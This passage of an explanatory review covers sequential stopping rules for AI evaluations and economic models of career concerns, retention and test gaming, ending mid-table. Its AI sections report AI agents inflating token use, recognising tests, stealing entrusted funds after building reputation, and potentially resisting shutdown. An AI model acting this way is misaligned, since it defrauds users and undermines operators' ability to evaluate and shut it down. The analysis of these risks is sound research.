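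Optstop estimates the model's score as it goes, together with a credible interval, a range that contains the true score with a stated probability (97 percent by default). It stops under either of two rules:

- **Precision:** the interval is narrower than a width the evaluator has chosen. In Pilditch's tests this was 5 percentage points, or about 2.5 either side of the estimate.
- **Stabilisation:** the interval has almost stopped shrinking. The tool fits a line to its recent widths and stops if the slope is close to zero and isn't getting steeper.

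If the evaluation meets neither rule, it runs to its planned end. Optstop applies the rules both to repeated runs of a single task and to the model's average over a group of tasks. For the group average, it uses a hierarchical statistical model, which uses results from other tasks to help estimate performance on tasks with few runs, while still allowing some tasks to be harder than others.

If a model succeeds only rarely, a string of failures can produce a narrow interval around zero, and the evaluator may stop just before the model does something important, such as completing a cyberattack. When the estimated success rate is below 1 percent, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before checking it against the target. A target of 5 points then requires an interval narrower than 1 point. The tool also makes the stabilisation rule five times stricter.

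Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 tasks and ten runs per task. Three used pass-or-fail scores: GPT-3.5 Turbo on hard problems from the MATH benchmark (about 5 percent correct), GPT-4o on the science questions of GPQA Diamond (50 percent) and GPT-4o on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU (83 percent). The other six used WritingBench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote texts limited to 50, 500 or 5,000 tokens, to produce poor, middling and good work, and Pilditch analysed each set both as ratings from 0 to 10 and as continuous scores. Every evaluation ran to the end while optstop recorded where it would have stopped, so he could compare the estimate at that point with the estimate from the full run.

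| Type of score | Runs saved, range | Runs saved, average |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 59–84% | 73% |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 57–92% | 75% |
| Continuous | 93–97% | 95% |

Across the nine settings, optstop would have saved 81 percent of the runs on average. The early estimates differed from the full ones by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most. The tool saves less on pass-or-fail scores because each result carries little information, and middling scores take more runs to estimate precisely than very high or low ones. When Pilditch compared the early and full results task by task, six settings met his standard for equivalence and three were inconclusive. In a pooled analysis of all nine, the average difference was negligible.

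These savings come from generous designs with 2,000 planned runs, and evaluations with fewer planned runs have less to save. Comparing the short run with the full run also can't reveal errors in the benchmark, because they affect both. A narrow interval may still miss the true value. In Pilditch's simulations, intervals that should have contained the true value 94 percent of the time did so only about 80 percent of the time.

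None of the nine settings had a success rate low enough to trigger the safeguard, so Pilditch tested it separately on artificial data, with the trigger raised from 1 to 10 percent. For a model with a true success rate of 0.65 percent, optstop without the safeguard stopped after 120 runs and estimated 2.7 percent. With the safeguard, it continued for 910 runs and estimated 0.8 percent. This supports the fivefold factor but is less reassuring about the default trigger of 1 percent. If optstop compares the trigger with its 2.7 percent estimate, the default would not have switched the safeguard on, and the evaluation would still have stopped after 120 runs.

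The safeguard also covers only rare successes. Pilditch argues that rare failures matter less when a model can clearly do a task. That is reasonable for measuring capability, but wrong for an operator choosing between failure rates of 1 and 5 percent. Such an operator should record each failure as a "success" so that the safeguard covers rare failures instead.

### A precise estimate or a settled decision

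An estimate may meet optstop's 5-point precision target and still not answer the operator's question. An interval from 0.5 to 5.4 percent is narrow enough, but it contains both failure rates the operator needs to tell apart. Wald's test stops when the evidence favours one action strongly enough, even if the exact failure rate is still uncertain. Pilditch recommends precision rules for describing how well a model performs, and rules like Wald's for choosing between alternatives specified in advance.

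Suppose an operator will keep an agent if its true pass rate is above 70 percent. The table shows roughly how many tests it needs before a 95 percent interval is precise to within 2.5 points, and before the interval excludes 70 percent. (These figures assume that the observed pass rate equals the true one, and ignore the extra tests needed to allow for repeated looks.)

| True pass rate | Tests for a precise estimate | Tests to settle the decision |
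|---|---|---|
| 80% | 983 | 62 |
| 75% | 1,153 | 288 |
| 71% | 1,266 | 7,910 |

A precision rule runs more than 900 unnecessary tests on the agent at 80 percent and stops testing the one at 71 percent before the decision is settled. But a rule that continues testing until the decision is settled can also run too many tests. If the agent is only a point above the cutoff, replacing it by mistake would do little harm, so avoiding that mistake is unlikely to justify thousands of tests.

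*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) offers both kinds of rule in one framework. The evaluator can stop when a score is precise, when it is clearly above or below a threshold, when one model is clearly better than another, or when further testing is unlikely to show a useful difference. The evaluator can also declare two models equivalent if they differ by less than a chosen margin. To allow for repeated looks at the results, the framework uses Pocock's 1977 method. The evaluator fixes the maximum number of looks in advance, and each look applies a stricter standard than a single test would, so that the total risk of a false alarm stays at 5 percent.

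Arviv and colleagues tried this on recorded results for 206 models that handle images and text. Estimating every model's score to within 2 points took 50 percent of the available examples. Discarding models once they were clearly below 60 points reduced this to 30 percent and eliminated 86 models early. In a test closer to the operator's problem, they checked whether a new model was at least 2 points better than the current one. They stopped once the answer was clear or such an improvement looked unlikely, which took 63 percent of the examples on average.

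The savings depend on how close the models are. Pairs more than 2 points apart usually needed at most 40 percent of the examples, while pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed all of them. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, also warns that close models may require almost the full set. An equivalence margin lets the evaluator stop when the difference is too small to matter. Arviv and colleagues did not correct for comparing many pairs at once, so their error rates apply to one comparison and not to a whole ranking. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) provides a guarantee that covers all ranks together, even if the evaluator stops testing some models early.

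### Weighing the next test against its cost

Unlike these rules, *AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts a price on each test. It covers image classifiers, where people must label each test image to find out whether the classifier got it wrong. If a label costs c and finding an error is worth v, the next label pays for itself as long as the chance of finding an error is above c/v. If a label costs $1 and finding an error is worth $20, the evaluator should stop when fewer than 5 percent of new labels reveal an error.

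This rule is best if the rate of discovery never rises, and AdaStop makes a falling rate more likely by starting with the images the classifier is least certain about. If the rate can rise, looking only one test ahead can be a mistake, as with the 60-percent test, where the first two tests add nothing. AdaStop estimates the current rate from the last 20 labels. On 10,000 images from the CIFAR-10 collection, it stopped after labelling 23.5 percent and found 945 of 1,196 errors. The net value was $16,552, compared with $13,920 for labelling everything.

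But four of the five other stopping rules in the same comparison did better. The fifth never stopped early, so it did no better than labelling everything. The best rule waited for 50 correct answers in a row and earned $18,272. AdaStop probably did worse because it estimates the error rate from only the last 20 labels. The estimate can therefore only be a multiple of 5 percent, and "below 5 percent" means 20 correct answers in a row. This also explains why Shen and colleagues got identical results for every threshold from 1 to 5 percent, though they attribute this to sharp drops in the error rate. Even if the true rate is 10 percent, twice the break-even level, a given run of 20 labels has a 12 percent chance of containing no errors, and AdaStop checks after every label, so it has many chances to stop too early. When Shen and colleagues chose images at random, so that the error rate stayed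 at about 12 percent, AdaStop stopped after labelling about 1 percent of them.

AdaStop also counts every error found as equally valuable, which suits a developer who intends to fix the errors. An operator deciding whether to keep the classifier benefits from finding another error only if it could change that decision.

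## A manager of unknown ability: career concerns and the decision to retain

A manager who knows that the board will review this quarter's results may work harder this quarter. Economists use the term "career concern" for an agent's incentive to influence what others conclude about its ability. Career concerns complicate evaluation because a good result may come from ability, which lasts, or from effort, which may stop after the review. An image classifier doesn't raise this problem, because it labels pictures the same way whether or not anyone is counting its errors.

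The standard model of career concerns comes from the economist Bengt Holmström. Eugene Fama had argued in 1980 that firms often don't need performance contracts, because managers already work hard to protect their reputation in the labour market. Holmström built a model to check this and found that it is true only under narrow conditions.

### Learning about ability from output

In each period, a manager's output is

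y = η + a + ε,

where η is ability, a is effort and ε is random noise. Employers see only the total. The manager doesn't know their own ability either, so everyone starts with the same belief, a normal distribution with mean m and precision h. The noise is also normal, with mean zero and precision k. Employers can't write a contract that pays for output. They pay in advance, and competition pushes the wage up to the output they expect, which is the mean m plus the effort they think the manager will make.

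After each period, employers subtract the effort they expected from the output they saw. If z is what remains, their belief changes as follows:

new mean = (hm + kz) / (h + k)

new precision = h + k

The new mean is an average of the old one and the latest observation, weighted by precision. Suppose ability has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, so their precisions are h = 1 and k = 0.25. If employers start with a mean of 0 and output is 2 higher than the effort they expected, they raise the mean to 0.25 × 2/1.25 = 0.4. The first observation therefore has a weight of 1/5, the second 1/6, the third 1/7 and the twenty-first 1/25. The precision of the estimate depends only on the number of observations, so a surprising result moves the estimate more than an ordinary one would but leaves employers equally confident in it.

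### Why effort fades

An extra unit of effort that employers don't expect raises z by one, which raises their estimate of the manager's ability in every later period. Wages follow that estimate, so the manager has a reason to work even though nobody pays for effort directly. In equilibrium, employers correctly anticipate the manager's effort and subtract it from output, so the effort doesn't fool them. But the manager can't stop working hard, because employers would then mistake the lower output for lower ability. Holmström compares this to a rat race.

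If employers know how much effort to expect, effort only adds a constant to output and doesn't obscure ability. Scores become less reliable evidence of ability when some agents can raise them more easily than others, which is the subject of the next section.

The manager increases effort until its marginal cost, g′(a), equals the discounted gain in future wages:

g′(a) = βk/h₁ + β²k/h₂ + β³k/h₃ + …

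Here β is the manager's discount factor, and h₁, h₂ and so on are the precision of the belief after one period, two periods and so on. As employers learn, precision rises and every term shrinks. Suppose β is 0.9 and effort costs a²/2, so the efficient effort is 1. The manager's effort is then 0.90 in the first period, 0.44 in the tenth and 0.29 in the twentieth, and it keeps falling toward zero. A more patient manager, with β at 0.95, starts at 1.36, which is above the efficient level.

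*Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects this formula. Holmström's published sum starts one period too early, as if effort could raise a wage that employers have already paid. In the example with β at 0.9, the error would put first-period effort at 1.15 instead of 0.90, so a manager who works slightly too little would appear to work too much.

Fading effort can also mislead an employer who assumes that effort is constant. Average output falls by 0.61 between the first and twentieth periods although ability is unchanged, so this employer would think the manager's ability had fallen by more than half a standard deviation.

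### Drifting ability

The manager keeps exerting effort if their ability keeps changing, because employers never finish learning about it. Suppose a random shock with mean zero alters the manager's ability each period. Old observations then become less informative, and the precision of employers' beliefs settles at the level where each new observation adds as much precision as the shock removes.

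Let μ be the weight that employers then put on their old estimate, which leaves 1 − μ for the newest observation. The steady level of effort satisfies

g′(a) = β(1 − μ) / (1 − βμ).

An extra unit of effort raises the next wage by 1 − μ. The effect on each later wage is smaller by a factor of μ, and the manager also discounts it by β, which gives the fraction on the right. The weight itself is μ = 1 + r/2 − √(r²/4 + r), where r is the variance of the drift divided by the variance of the noise. With the same noise and discount factor as before:

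| Standard deviation of the change in ability per period | Weight on the newest observation | Steady effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | falls to 0 | falls to 0 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 22% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.78 |

Reputation is a stronger incentive when a manager's ability is less stable. Managers also work harder when measurement is more accurate or when they are more patient, but their steady level of effort never exceeds the efficient level of 1.

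Heinsalu finds that this condition is correct, although it doesn't follow from Holmström's printed equation for drifting ability, which has an extra factor in a product. Holmström also compared fixed and drifting ability for a manager who doesn't discount the future. Heinsalu shows that this comparison has no definite answer, because part of the manager's utility is then infinite. The other results are qualitatively unchanged.

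### From setting a wage to keeping or replacing

In Holmström's model, employers pay a weak manager less but don't dismiss anyone. Since the wage always equals expected output, an employer has no particular reason to prefer a good manager to a bad one. Evaluation becomes useful for a retention decision if pay is fixed and a board can replace the manager. The board should then keep the manager if their estimated ability is above the replacement value.

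Before it evaluates, the board can't know what its new estimate will be, but it can work out how far the estimate is likely to move. After n more observations, the future mean is normally distributed around the current one, with variance

s² = 1/h − 1/(h + nk).

This is the amount by which the observations reduce the variance of the board's belief. Let d be the gap between the current mean and the replacement value, divided by s. The value of information is then

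s[φ(d) − dΦ(−d)],

where φ(d) is the height of the standard normal curve at d, and Φ(−d) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below −d. For a manager who starts above the replacement value, the formula gives the average amount by which the future estimate falls short of that value, counting zero when it doesn't. The board avoids this shortfall by replacing the manager. For a manager who starts equally far below it, the formula is the same, and the gain comes from discovering that some such managers are worth keeping.

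For a manager one standard deviation above the replacement value, with noise again twice the spread of ability, one observation gives s = 0.447 and d = 2.24. The board has a 1.3 percent chance of replacing the manager, and the observation is worth 0.0020. After five observations, the chance is 9.0 percent. The table shows how much each observation adds for this manager and two others.

| Observation | Manager at the replacement value | One standard deviation above | Two standard deviations above |
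|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1784 | 0.0020 | less than 0.0001 |
| Second | 0.0519 | 0.0078 | less than 0.0001 |
| Third | 0.0308 | 0.0083 | 0.0002 |
| Fourth | 0.0209 | 0.0071 | 0.0003 |
| Fifth | 0.0153 | 0.0059 | 0.0003 |
| Total for five | 0.2974 | 0.0310 | 0.0008 |
| Perfect information | 0.3989 | 0.0833 | 0.0085 |

(Values are in standard deviations of ability, for each period the decision lasts.)

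A normally distributed measurement always has some value, unlike the 60-percent test, because even a single result could be bad enough to change the decision. But in the middle column the marginal value still rises before it falls, so looking only one observation ahead is again a mistake. At a price of 0.005 per observation, a batch of five has a net value of 0.006 in that column. No number of observations is worth buying at that price for the manager two standard deviations above the replacement value. For the manager at the replacement value, returns diminish from the start.

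The manager also has most to gain from impressing the board when the gap is small. If they make an extra effort that the board doesn't expect and raise output by 0.1 in a single observed period, their chance of being kept rises by 1.8 percentage points at the replacement value and by 0.14 points one standard deviation above it. Managers therefore have most reason to influence the evaluations that are worth most to a board.

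Hiring a replacement can be worth more than the average newcomer's ability, because the board can learn about the newcomer too. Suppose two periods remain, newcomers have an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the board knows that its current manager's ability is exactly 0.05. Keeping this manager for both periods yields 0.10. A newcomer yields 0 on average in the first period, but the board can then keep them if they look better than average and otherwise hire someone else. That choice is worth 0.178 (first column of the table), so the board should replace its manager, even though the manager is slightly better than the average newcomer. Without hiring costs, the break-even ability is 0.089.

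### A principal who cannot commit

The board in this example can do whatever is best after each result. Banks and Sundaram (1998), in *Optimal Retention in Agency Problems*, study a long-lived principal who has the same freedom and faces a series of short-lived agents. The agents differ in type and also choose how to act, and the principal can influence them only by keeping or replacing them. The principal can't commit to a rule in advance, so a threat to dismiss an agent who is still worth keeping isn't credible.

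Under general conditions, there are equilibria in which the principal keeps an agent only if the reward the agent generates meets a cutoff. Better agents choose better actions, so results help the principal distinguish them from weaker ones. A retained agent's productivity necessarily declines over time, but retained agents are still more productive on average than untried ones because the principal has removed many of the weaker agents.

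A decline after retention is therefore not evidence that keeping the agent was a mistake. The useful comparison is with an untried agent rather than with its own earlier results. Suppose the board hires managers with an average ability of 0, observes each for one period and keeps those whose estimated ability is positive. With the noise used above, the managers it keeps have an average ability of 0.36. Their effort could fall 0.36 below a newcomer's before the average newcomer became the better choice.

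Banks and Sundaram also find that agents of any given type are more productive when the principal is unsure of their type than when everyone knows it, because the agents then have something to prove. But the principal doesn't gain from the uncertainty, except in cases that Banks and Sundaram regard as uninteresting.

### Replacing an agent with a good reputation

So far the board has decided by comparing estimated ability with a replacement value. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) shows that this can be the wrong comparison when effort varies over a career. Its main example is elections. Some politicians are good types who always work, while the rest are opportunists who like holding office but dislike effort. Each voter sees the incumbent's past performance and decides whether to keep them or draw a new politician from the pool.

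In some equilibria, voters replace an incumbent who is more likely than a newcomer to be good. Suppose half of all newcomers are good, the incumbent is good with probability 0.6, and good types always work. If opportunists work 90 percent of the time when new but only half the time once they have built up this reputation, expected effort is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 from a newcomer and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80 from the incumbent. Voters should then choose the newcomer, because future performance depends on how often opportunists work as well as on the probability that a politician is good.

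The main theorem shows that if effort is only a small burden, politicians are patient and performance is a precise signal of effort, there is an equilibrium in which even opportunists always work. Under the same conditions, there are also equilibria in which opportunists keep returning to office and shirking. If conditions are too unfavourable for any equilibrium in which opportunists always work, every equilibrium settles in the long run on a good politician who stays in office forever, because opportunists shirk, their performance reveals them and voters remove them.

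So a more precise evaluation isn't always better, even over the long run. It can make full effort possible from the start but also remove the guarantee that voters will end up with a good politician. Which equilibrium prevails then depends on what voters and politicians expect of each other. The theorem relies on voters who think only about the current period and on politicians whose type never changes.

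### Choosing when to evaluate

A principal who can commit can also fix the dates of evaluations in advance. In *Dynamic Evaluation Design*, Smolin (2017) analyses a firm that can evaluate an agent's past performance at no cost, as often as it likes. The agent doesn't know their own productivity, earns a wage proportional to their expected productivity, and can quit at any time for a safe alternative. In this model the agent, not the firm, ends the relationship.

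In Smolin's example, half of all agents never succeed, and the other half succeed in half of all periods. The agent and the firm share expected output equally, so an agent of unknown type earns 1/8 per period. The safe alternative pays 1/5. A success raises the agent's wage to 1/4 permanently, because only a productive agent can succeed.

| Evaluation policy | What the agent does | Agent's payoff | Firm's payoff |
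|---|---|---|---|
| None | Quits at once | 0.200 | 0 |
| After every period | Quits after two periods without a success | 0.214 | 0.095 |
| Once, after ten periods | Waits, then quits if there was no success | 0.200 | 0.125 |

(Smolin gives the first two rows to fewer decimals. The third follows from the same assumptions.)

Without any evaluation, the agent has nothing to wait for. If the firm evaluates constantly, a quarter of the productive agents have no success in the first two periods and leave. By the tenth period, fewer than one in a thousand productive agents still lack a success, so a single review then loses almost none of them. The agent will wait at most ten periods, and waiting that long leaves them no better off than taking the safe alternative. Smolin proves more generally that the firm's best policies are efficient and leave the agent with no surplus.

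This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, which is about a decision-maker who uses information for their own benefit. Here the agent acts on the evaluation, and the agent's goals differ from the firm's. The firm also has to keep its promise not to reveal results early, and Smolin suggests that a human resources department can provide that commitment.

An agent may also be able to prevent an evaluation. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Endogenous Vindication*, consider an expert whose clients can start a project only with the expert's approval. If clients work hard on the project, a failure reflects more badly on the expert. Making that work easier can therefore lead an expert who worries about future income to withhold approval permanently, so nobody learns how good the expert is. They also show that the expert's choice need not follow a simple cutoff in reputation. In one example, a success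 improves the expert's reputation to a level at which the expert stops giving advice.

### Which parts apply to an AI system

The updating formulas apply to an AI system about as well as to a manager, because its operator is also unsure of its ability and sees noisy results. Neither formula depends on the agent having a career. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning*, define an AI agent's reputation as the updated belief about its type given its history of jobs, reviews and benchmark scores. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) uses a similar framework in which an agent has a separate, unobservable ability for each kind of task, so a good record in one may be weak evidence of ability in another.

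The account of effort is harder to transfer. A language model receives no wage, and there is no general reason to expect it to work harder because an operator might replace it next month. If the threat of replacement doesn't affect its effort, the operator can ignore the fading effort in Holmström's model. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* says it is still debated whether AI agents have hidden-effort problems at all, and mentions agents that save on computation as a possible case. Zhang and colleagues are more confident that agents have such problems. They point out that customers often pay by the token, which gives an agent trained to maximise its developer's profits a reason to write needlessly long answers.

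That example suggests that the party with a career is often the developer. A developer's future sales depend on what customers believe about its models, and it can choose how much computation to spend on each answer. Holmström's reasoning would then predict high effort while customers are still forming an opinion, and less once they have made up their minds. This is a prediction from the model and not an observed pattern, but an operator can check for it by repeating old tests on a system it has used for some time. (Some AI systems can recognise tests, which makes such a check less reliable. The section on an AI coding assistant takes this up.)

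An operator can learn about an AI system's ability much faster than a firm can learn about a manager's, because a manager produces one set of results per quarter, while the operator can run 1,000 copies of the system at once, all with the same underlying ability. If each copy provides one observation, and the noise is again twice the spread of ability, the standard deviation of the operator's belief about ability falls from 1 to 0.06 in a single round. Any career concern based on uncertainty about ability would then disappear almost immediately. As with repeated runs of a benchmark, this assumes that the copies' errors are independent.

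Copying also makes evaluation more valuable, because one decision covers every copy. For an agent one standard deviation above its replacement value, the best number of observations was five at a price of 0.005 each. If the decision applies to 1,000 copies, each observation is worth 1,000 times as much, and the best number rises to about 300.

Updates have the opposite effect. In Holmström's model, ability drifts by a similar amount in every period, but a new version can change an AI system's ability all at once. Suppose an operator has 1,000 observations of a system when the developer installs an update that changes its ability by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. The operator's uncertainty rises from 0.06 to 0.50, and the 1,000 old observations are now worth about as much as 12 of the new version. Zhang and colleagues also allow for the possibility that an agent changes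 its own type by training itself or learning on the job.

In *Replacement and Reputation*, a politician who leaves office never comes back, but an operator can often reinstall an earlier version of an AI system if its developer still offers it. Replacing a system by mistake may therefore do less harm than replacing a politician by mistake.

### Reputation when an agent can start again

Career concerns work only if the record follows the agent. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, study agents that can abandon an identity and create a new one, as software agents can on some blockchain-based markets. A higher average rating and a longer record both improve an agent's reputation and bring in more business. In each period, the agent can provide honest service for a fee, or take the money customers have entrusted to it and start again with a poor reputation or a new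 name.

A better reputation increases both the future fees an agent would lose if caught stealing and the amount it could steal. Suppose an agent earns a fee of 2 percent on the money it handles in each period and has a discount factor of 0.95. If its reputation stays the same, the present value of honest work is 0.02/(1 − 0.95) = 0.4 times the amount it handles per period. Suppose also that a new identity costs $200 to set up and, for simplicity, brings in no business afterwards.

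| Money handled per period | Value of staying honest | Value of stealing it | Better choice for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $40 | −$100 | Honest |
| $300 | $120 | $100 | Honest |
| $1,000 | $400 | $800 | Steal |

Customers came to trust the agent with $1,000 because it had behaved honestly at lower stakes, where honesty paid better than stealing. With a discount factor of 0.99, honest work would be worth twice the amount handled, so the agent would never steal. Gatta and colleagues derive conditions under which the temptation rises with reputation, and stress that a rising temptation doesn't by itself mean the agent will cheat.

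They also analyse a deposit that the agent loses if it cheats. A deposit of half the money handled would reduce the gain from stealing $1,000 to $300, which is less than the value of staying honest. In this example, the deposit would deter theft of up to $2,000 per period. But an agent that has to lock up money earns less from honest work, so it may also spend less on quality. These results are theoretical and don't establish whether real AI agents respond to reputation in this way.

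### Simulated and real responses to incentives

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, looks at that question for personal AI assistants with a lasting memory and identity. In Su's model, an agent works hard only if it values the future enough, and resetting its memory and record means the future no longer affects its choice. The threshold for the discount factor is (v − u)/v, where u is the agent's payoff per period from high effort and v is its larger payoff from low effort.

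Suppose the agent gets a bonus of 1 for each success. With high effort, it succeeds 90 percent of the time at a cost of 0.5, and with low effort, it succeeds half the time at no cost. Its expected payoff is 0.4 with high effort and 0.5 with low effort, so the threshold is 0.2. This formula appears to be too optimistic, because it assumes the principal always detects low effort. In Su's set-up, the principal sees only failures, and an agent can succeed with low effort or fail with high effort. If the bonuses end after the first failure, the threshold rises to 0.4.

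Most of Su's evidence comes from a simulation of 3,000 tasks per run. A full system of bonuses, audits, permissions and task routing raised verified success from 54 to 81 percent. But the simulated agent responds to incentives because Su programmed it to. Its average effort under the full system was 0.56. Only that system included a built-in motivation term, which would produce an effort of 0.30 without any other incentive. Removing the benefits of long service changed the return on computing costs by only 0.1 percent, so the simulation doesn't show that continuity matters. Su's explanation is that the other incentives were already strong enough in the settings used.

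Su also ran 240 trials with two real language models. Half the prompts said that the model's bonus and "continued employment" depended on success. With the smaller model and a fixed computing budget, the success rate was 90 percent under neutral prompts and 87 percent under employment prompts, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.62). Sending the more valuable tasks to a stronger model, with more computation and a second attempt after a failure, raised the success rate to 100 percent.

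This is weak evidence against career concerns in language models. The models succeeded every time on three of the four kinds of task, so the employment prompt could have raised success only on the 15 scheduling tasks in each condition. The prompt was also only a claim, since nothing happened to a model that failed. Su has not tested the incentive system in a live product.

An operator who managed to give an AI system a stake in being kept would also create a new risk. Su notes that whatever makes continued operation valuable to an agent also makes termination a loss for it, and that a sufficiently capable agent could learn to protect itself from shutdown. Su's proposals include keeping an agent's permissions low until it has a verified record and ensuring that its principal can easily reset it at any time.

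## Agents who prepare for the test: how a more precise evaluation can select worse

A firm that hires programmers through a coding test will attract applicants who have spent weeks on practice problems. The practice raises their scores but may not improve their work much. In Holmström's model, effort produced output, and employers could subtract its effect because they knew how much effort to expect. A hiring firm can't do this if some applicants prepare and others don't. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (Si and Zhou, 2026) shows that a more precise test can then lead the firm to select worse applicants, even if the test is free.

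### How the model works

1. The agent knows its own type θ and chooses an amount of effort e, which costs it e/θ. Better agents therefore prepare more cheaply.
2. The principal sees a score equal to effort plus random noise. It sees neither the effort nor the type.
3. The principal approves or rejects the agent. Approval is worth 1 to every agent. It is worth v(θ) to the principal, which is negative for bad types. Rejection gives both sides 0.

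The principal values effort only as a sign of the agent's type. In Si and Zhou's numerical example, types are uniformly distributed between 5 and 15, and the principal's payoff from approving an agent of type θ is v(θ) = θ − 11. The 40 percent of agents with types above 11 are good. The average type is 10, so approving everyone would lose an average of 1 per agent, and without a test the principal rejects everyone. If the principal could see each agent's type, it would earn an average of 0.80 per agent.

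The principal approves any score above some standard. A little effort is a waste for the agent, because the score will probably still fall short. Agents therefore either make no effort or aim past the standard, and there is a lowest type that finds preparation worthwhile. (If nobody prepares, scores are uninformative and the principal rejects everyone, so that is always an equilibrium too. Si and Zhou study the one with preparation, which is better for both sides when precision is high.)

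### Two benefits and a cost

A more precise evaluation directly reduces the chance that unprepared agents pass by luck and that prepared agents fail by bad luck. But it also makes preparation more rewarding, so weaker agents start to prepare. Si and Zhou call this the strategic effect.

They plot the principal's payoff for two kinds of noise, and in both cases the payoff rises and then falls as the test becomes more precise. The table applies their equations to one of these kinds, in which a random variable with density ½e^(−|z|) is multiplied by a scale factor. A lower factor means a more precise test.

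| Noise scale | Lowest type that prepares | Unprepared agents who pass | Type-13 agents who pass | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.7 | 10% | 77% | 0.44 |
| 2.5 | 9.7 | 7% | 81% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 8.8 | 4% | 85% | 0.43 |
| 1.5 | 8.2 | 2% | 88% | 0.36 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 0.2% | 92% | 0.30 |
| close to 0 | 7.8 | 0% | 100% | 0.28 |

Halving the noise from 2 to 1 would raise the principal's payoff by 0.10 if the same agents prepared. But agents with types between 7.9 and 8.8 now prepare too, and approving most of them lowers the payoff by 0.23.

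At high precision, the strategic effect outweighs the direct benefits of a more precise test. Once unprepared agents almost never pass and prepared agents almost always do, few random errors remain to be removed, but an agent who switches to preparing raises its chance of approval from nearly 0 to nearly 1. At low precision, the direct benefits outweigh the strategic effect, because the agents who switch have types just below 11 and approving them does little harm. With almost no noise, the principal approves 72 percent of agents, and 45 percent of those are bad.

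### Committing to a higher standard

With a noiseless test, a standard of 11 would solve the principal's problem. An agent of type 10 would have to spend 11/10 to meet it, which is more than approval is worth, so only good agents would prepare.

The principal can't stick to that standard if it decides after seeing the scores. If the scores are slightly noisy, one just below 11 almost certainly comes from a good agent who prepared and had bad luck, so the principal would rather approve it. Agents foresee this leniency and weaker ones prepare, until the standard has fallen to about 7.8. It stops falling there because weaker agents leave themselves a smaller safety margin above the standard, so too many of the borderline scores are theirs for those scores to be worth approving.

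Si and Zhou prove that a principal who can announce a standard and keep to it always gains from a more precise evaluation. The principal chooses a standard high enough to deter every bad type, even though this loses some good ones. In the example, the principal's payoff rises from 0.48 at a noise scale of 3 to 0.65 at 2 and 0.74 at 1, and approaches 0.80 as the noise disappears.

A principal could instead commit to a noisy test, but the best it can then achieve is 0.46. It also has to choose the test publicly. If it can switch tests in private, it will always use the most precise one, because more precision helps after agents have prepared. Agents expect this and prepare as they would for the most precise test.

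Competition can replace a formal commitment. If two agents apply for one position, choosing the higher scorer is the principal's best option both before and after seeing the results, so the principal has no reason to become lenient. As the noise in the evaluation disappears, the better agent always wins. Si and Zhou suggest that a fixed quota of approvals could help similarly.

### When precision always helps

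If the principal's initial opinion of the agents is high enough, the principal approves everyone regardless of the score, and nobody prepares. In the example, this would happen if the lowest acceptable type were 9.1 or less instead of 11. If it were between 9.1 and 10, the principal would approve an untested agent, but the problem could still arise. Screening newcomers is therefore riskier in this respect than reviewing an agent the principal already trusts a great deal.

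The agent's reward also has to jump at some score. Si and Zhou give a counterexample in which the reward is the agent's estimated ability, as with Holmström's wages. Each agent can push its result above its natural level, but doing so lowers its payoff by an amount that grows with the square of the distance. In equilibrium, every agent inflates its result by the same amount k, so the principal can subtract k.

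| Standard deviation of the noise | Inflation by every agent | Value of the test at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.36 |

(Ability has a standard deviation of 1. The last column is the gain to a principal who uses the estimate for a separate keep-or-replace decision.)

A more precise test makes everyone inflate their results more but still becomes more informative, so stronger incentives to prepare are harmless by themselves. The damage comes from agents who jump from no effort to a lot of it, as they do when there is a pass mark. In Si and Zhou's simulations, the principal's payoff shows the same fall both when the cost of effort rises more than proportionally and when the agent can only choose whether to prepare.

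In all these versions, better agents are also better at preparing. Frankel and Kartik, whom Si and Zhou cite, instead study agents who differ separately in quality and in skill at gaming a test. As the stakes rise, these agents' scores become more informative about gaming skill and less about quality.

Si and Zhou's result is theoretical. They cite firms that stay just below the size at which tax enforcement becomes stricter, and households that rearrange their assets to qualify for public long-term care. These examples are good evidence that people respond to thresholds, but they don't show that a more precise test has made any principal worse off.

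### Watching a record that the agent can improve

An agent in a continuing relationship can prepare all the time. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2021) models an investor who watches a startup's performance reports and decides when to withdraw. A good startup has a noisy record with a steady upward trend, while a bad one has no trend but can imitate a good one at a cost. The investor gets chances to withdraw at random times, and takes one if it thinks the probability that the startup is good is below a cutoff.

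A bad startup that cares enough about the future imitates most when the belief is at this cutoff. It imitates less when its reputation is secure and gives up when its reputation is hopeless. If the investor can act often enough, average performance therefore improves as the belief falls towards the cutoff. Ekmekci and colleagues compare this with the coffee chain Luckin, the blood-testing company Theranos and the office-rental company WeWork, which reported strong growth shortly before investors abandoned them. These three well-known failures fit the model but are not a test of it.

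A clearer record can make the investor's information useless. Suppose a bad startup earns 2 a year if it doesn't imitate a good one and 1 a year if it does, and discounts the future at a rate of 0.5 a year. If the record is almost perfectly clear, a bad startup that doesn't imitate is exposed at once and survives only until the investor's next chance to withdraw. If the investor has λ chances a year on average, not imitating is then worth 2/(0.5 + λ). Imitating forever is worth 1/0.5 = 2. So the startup prefers to imitate if the investor can act more than once every two years on average.

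| Chances to withdraw | What a bad startup does | Investor's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Once in three years | Reveals itself | 0.20 |
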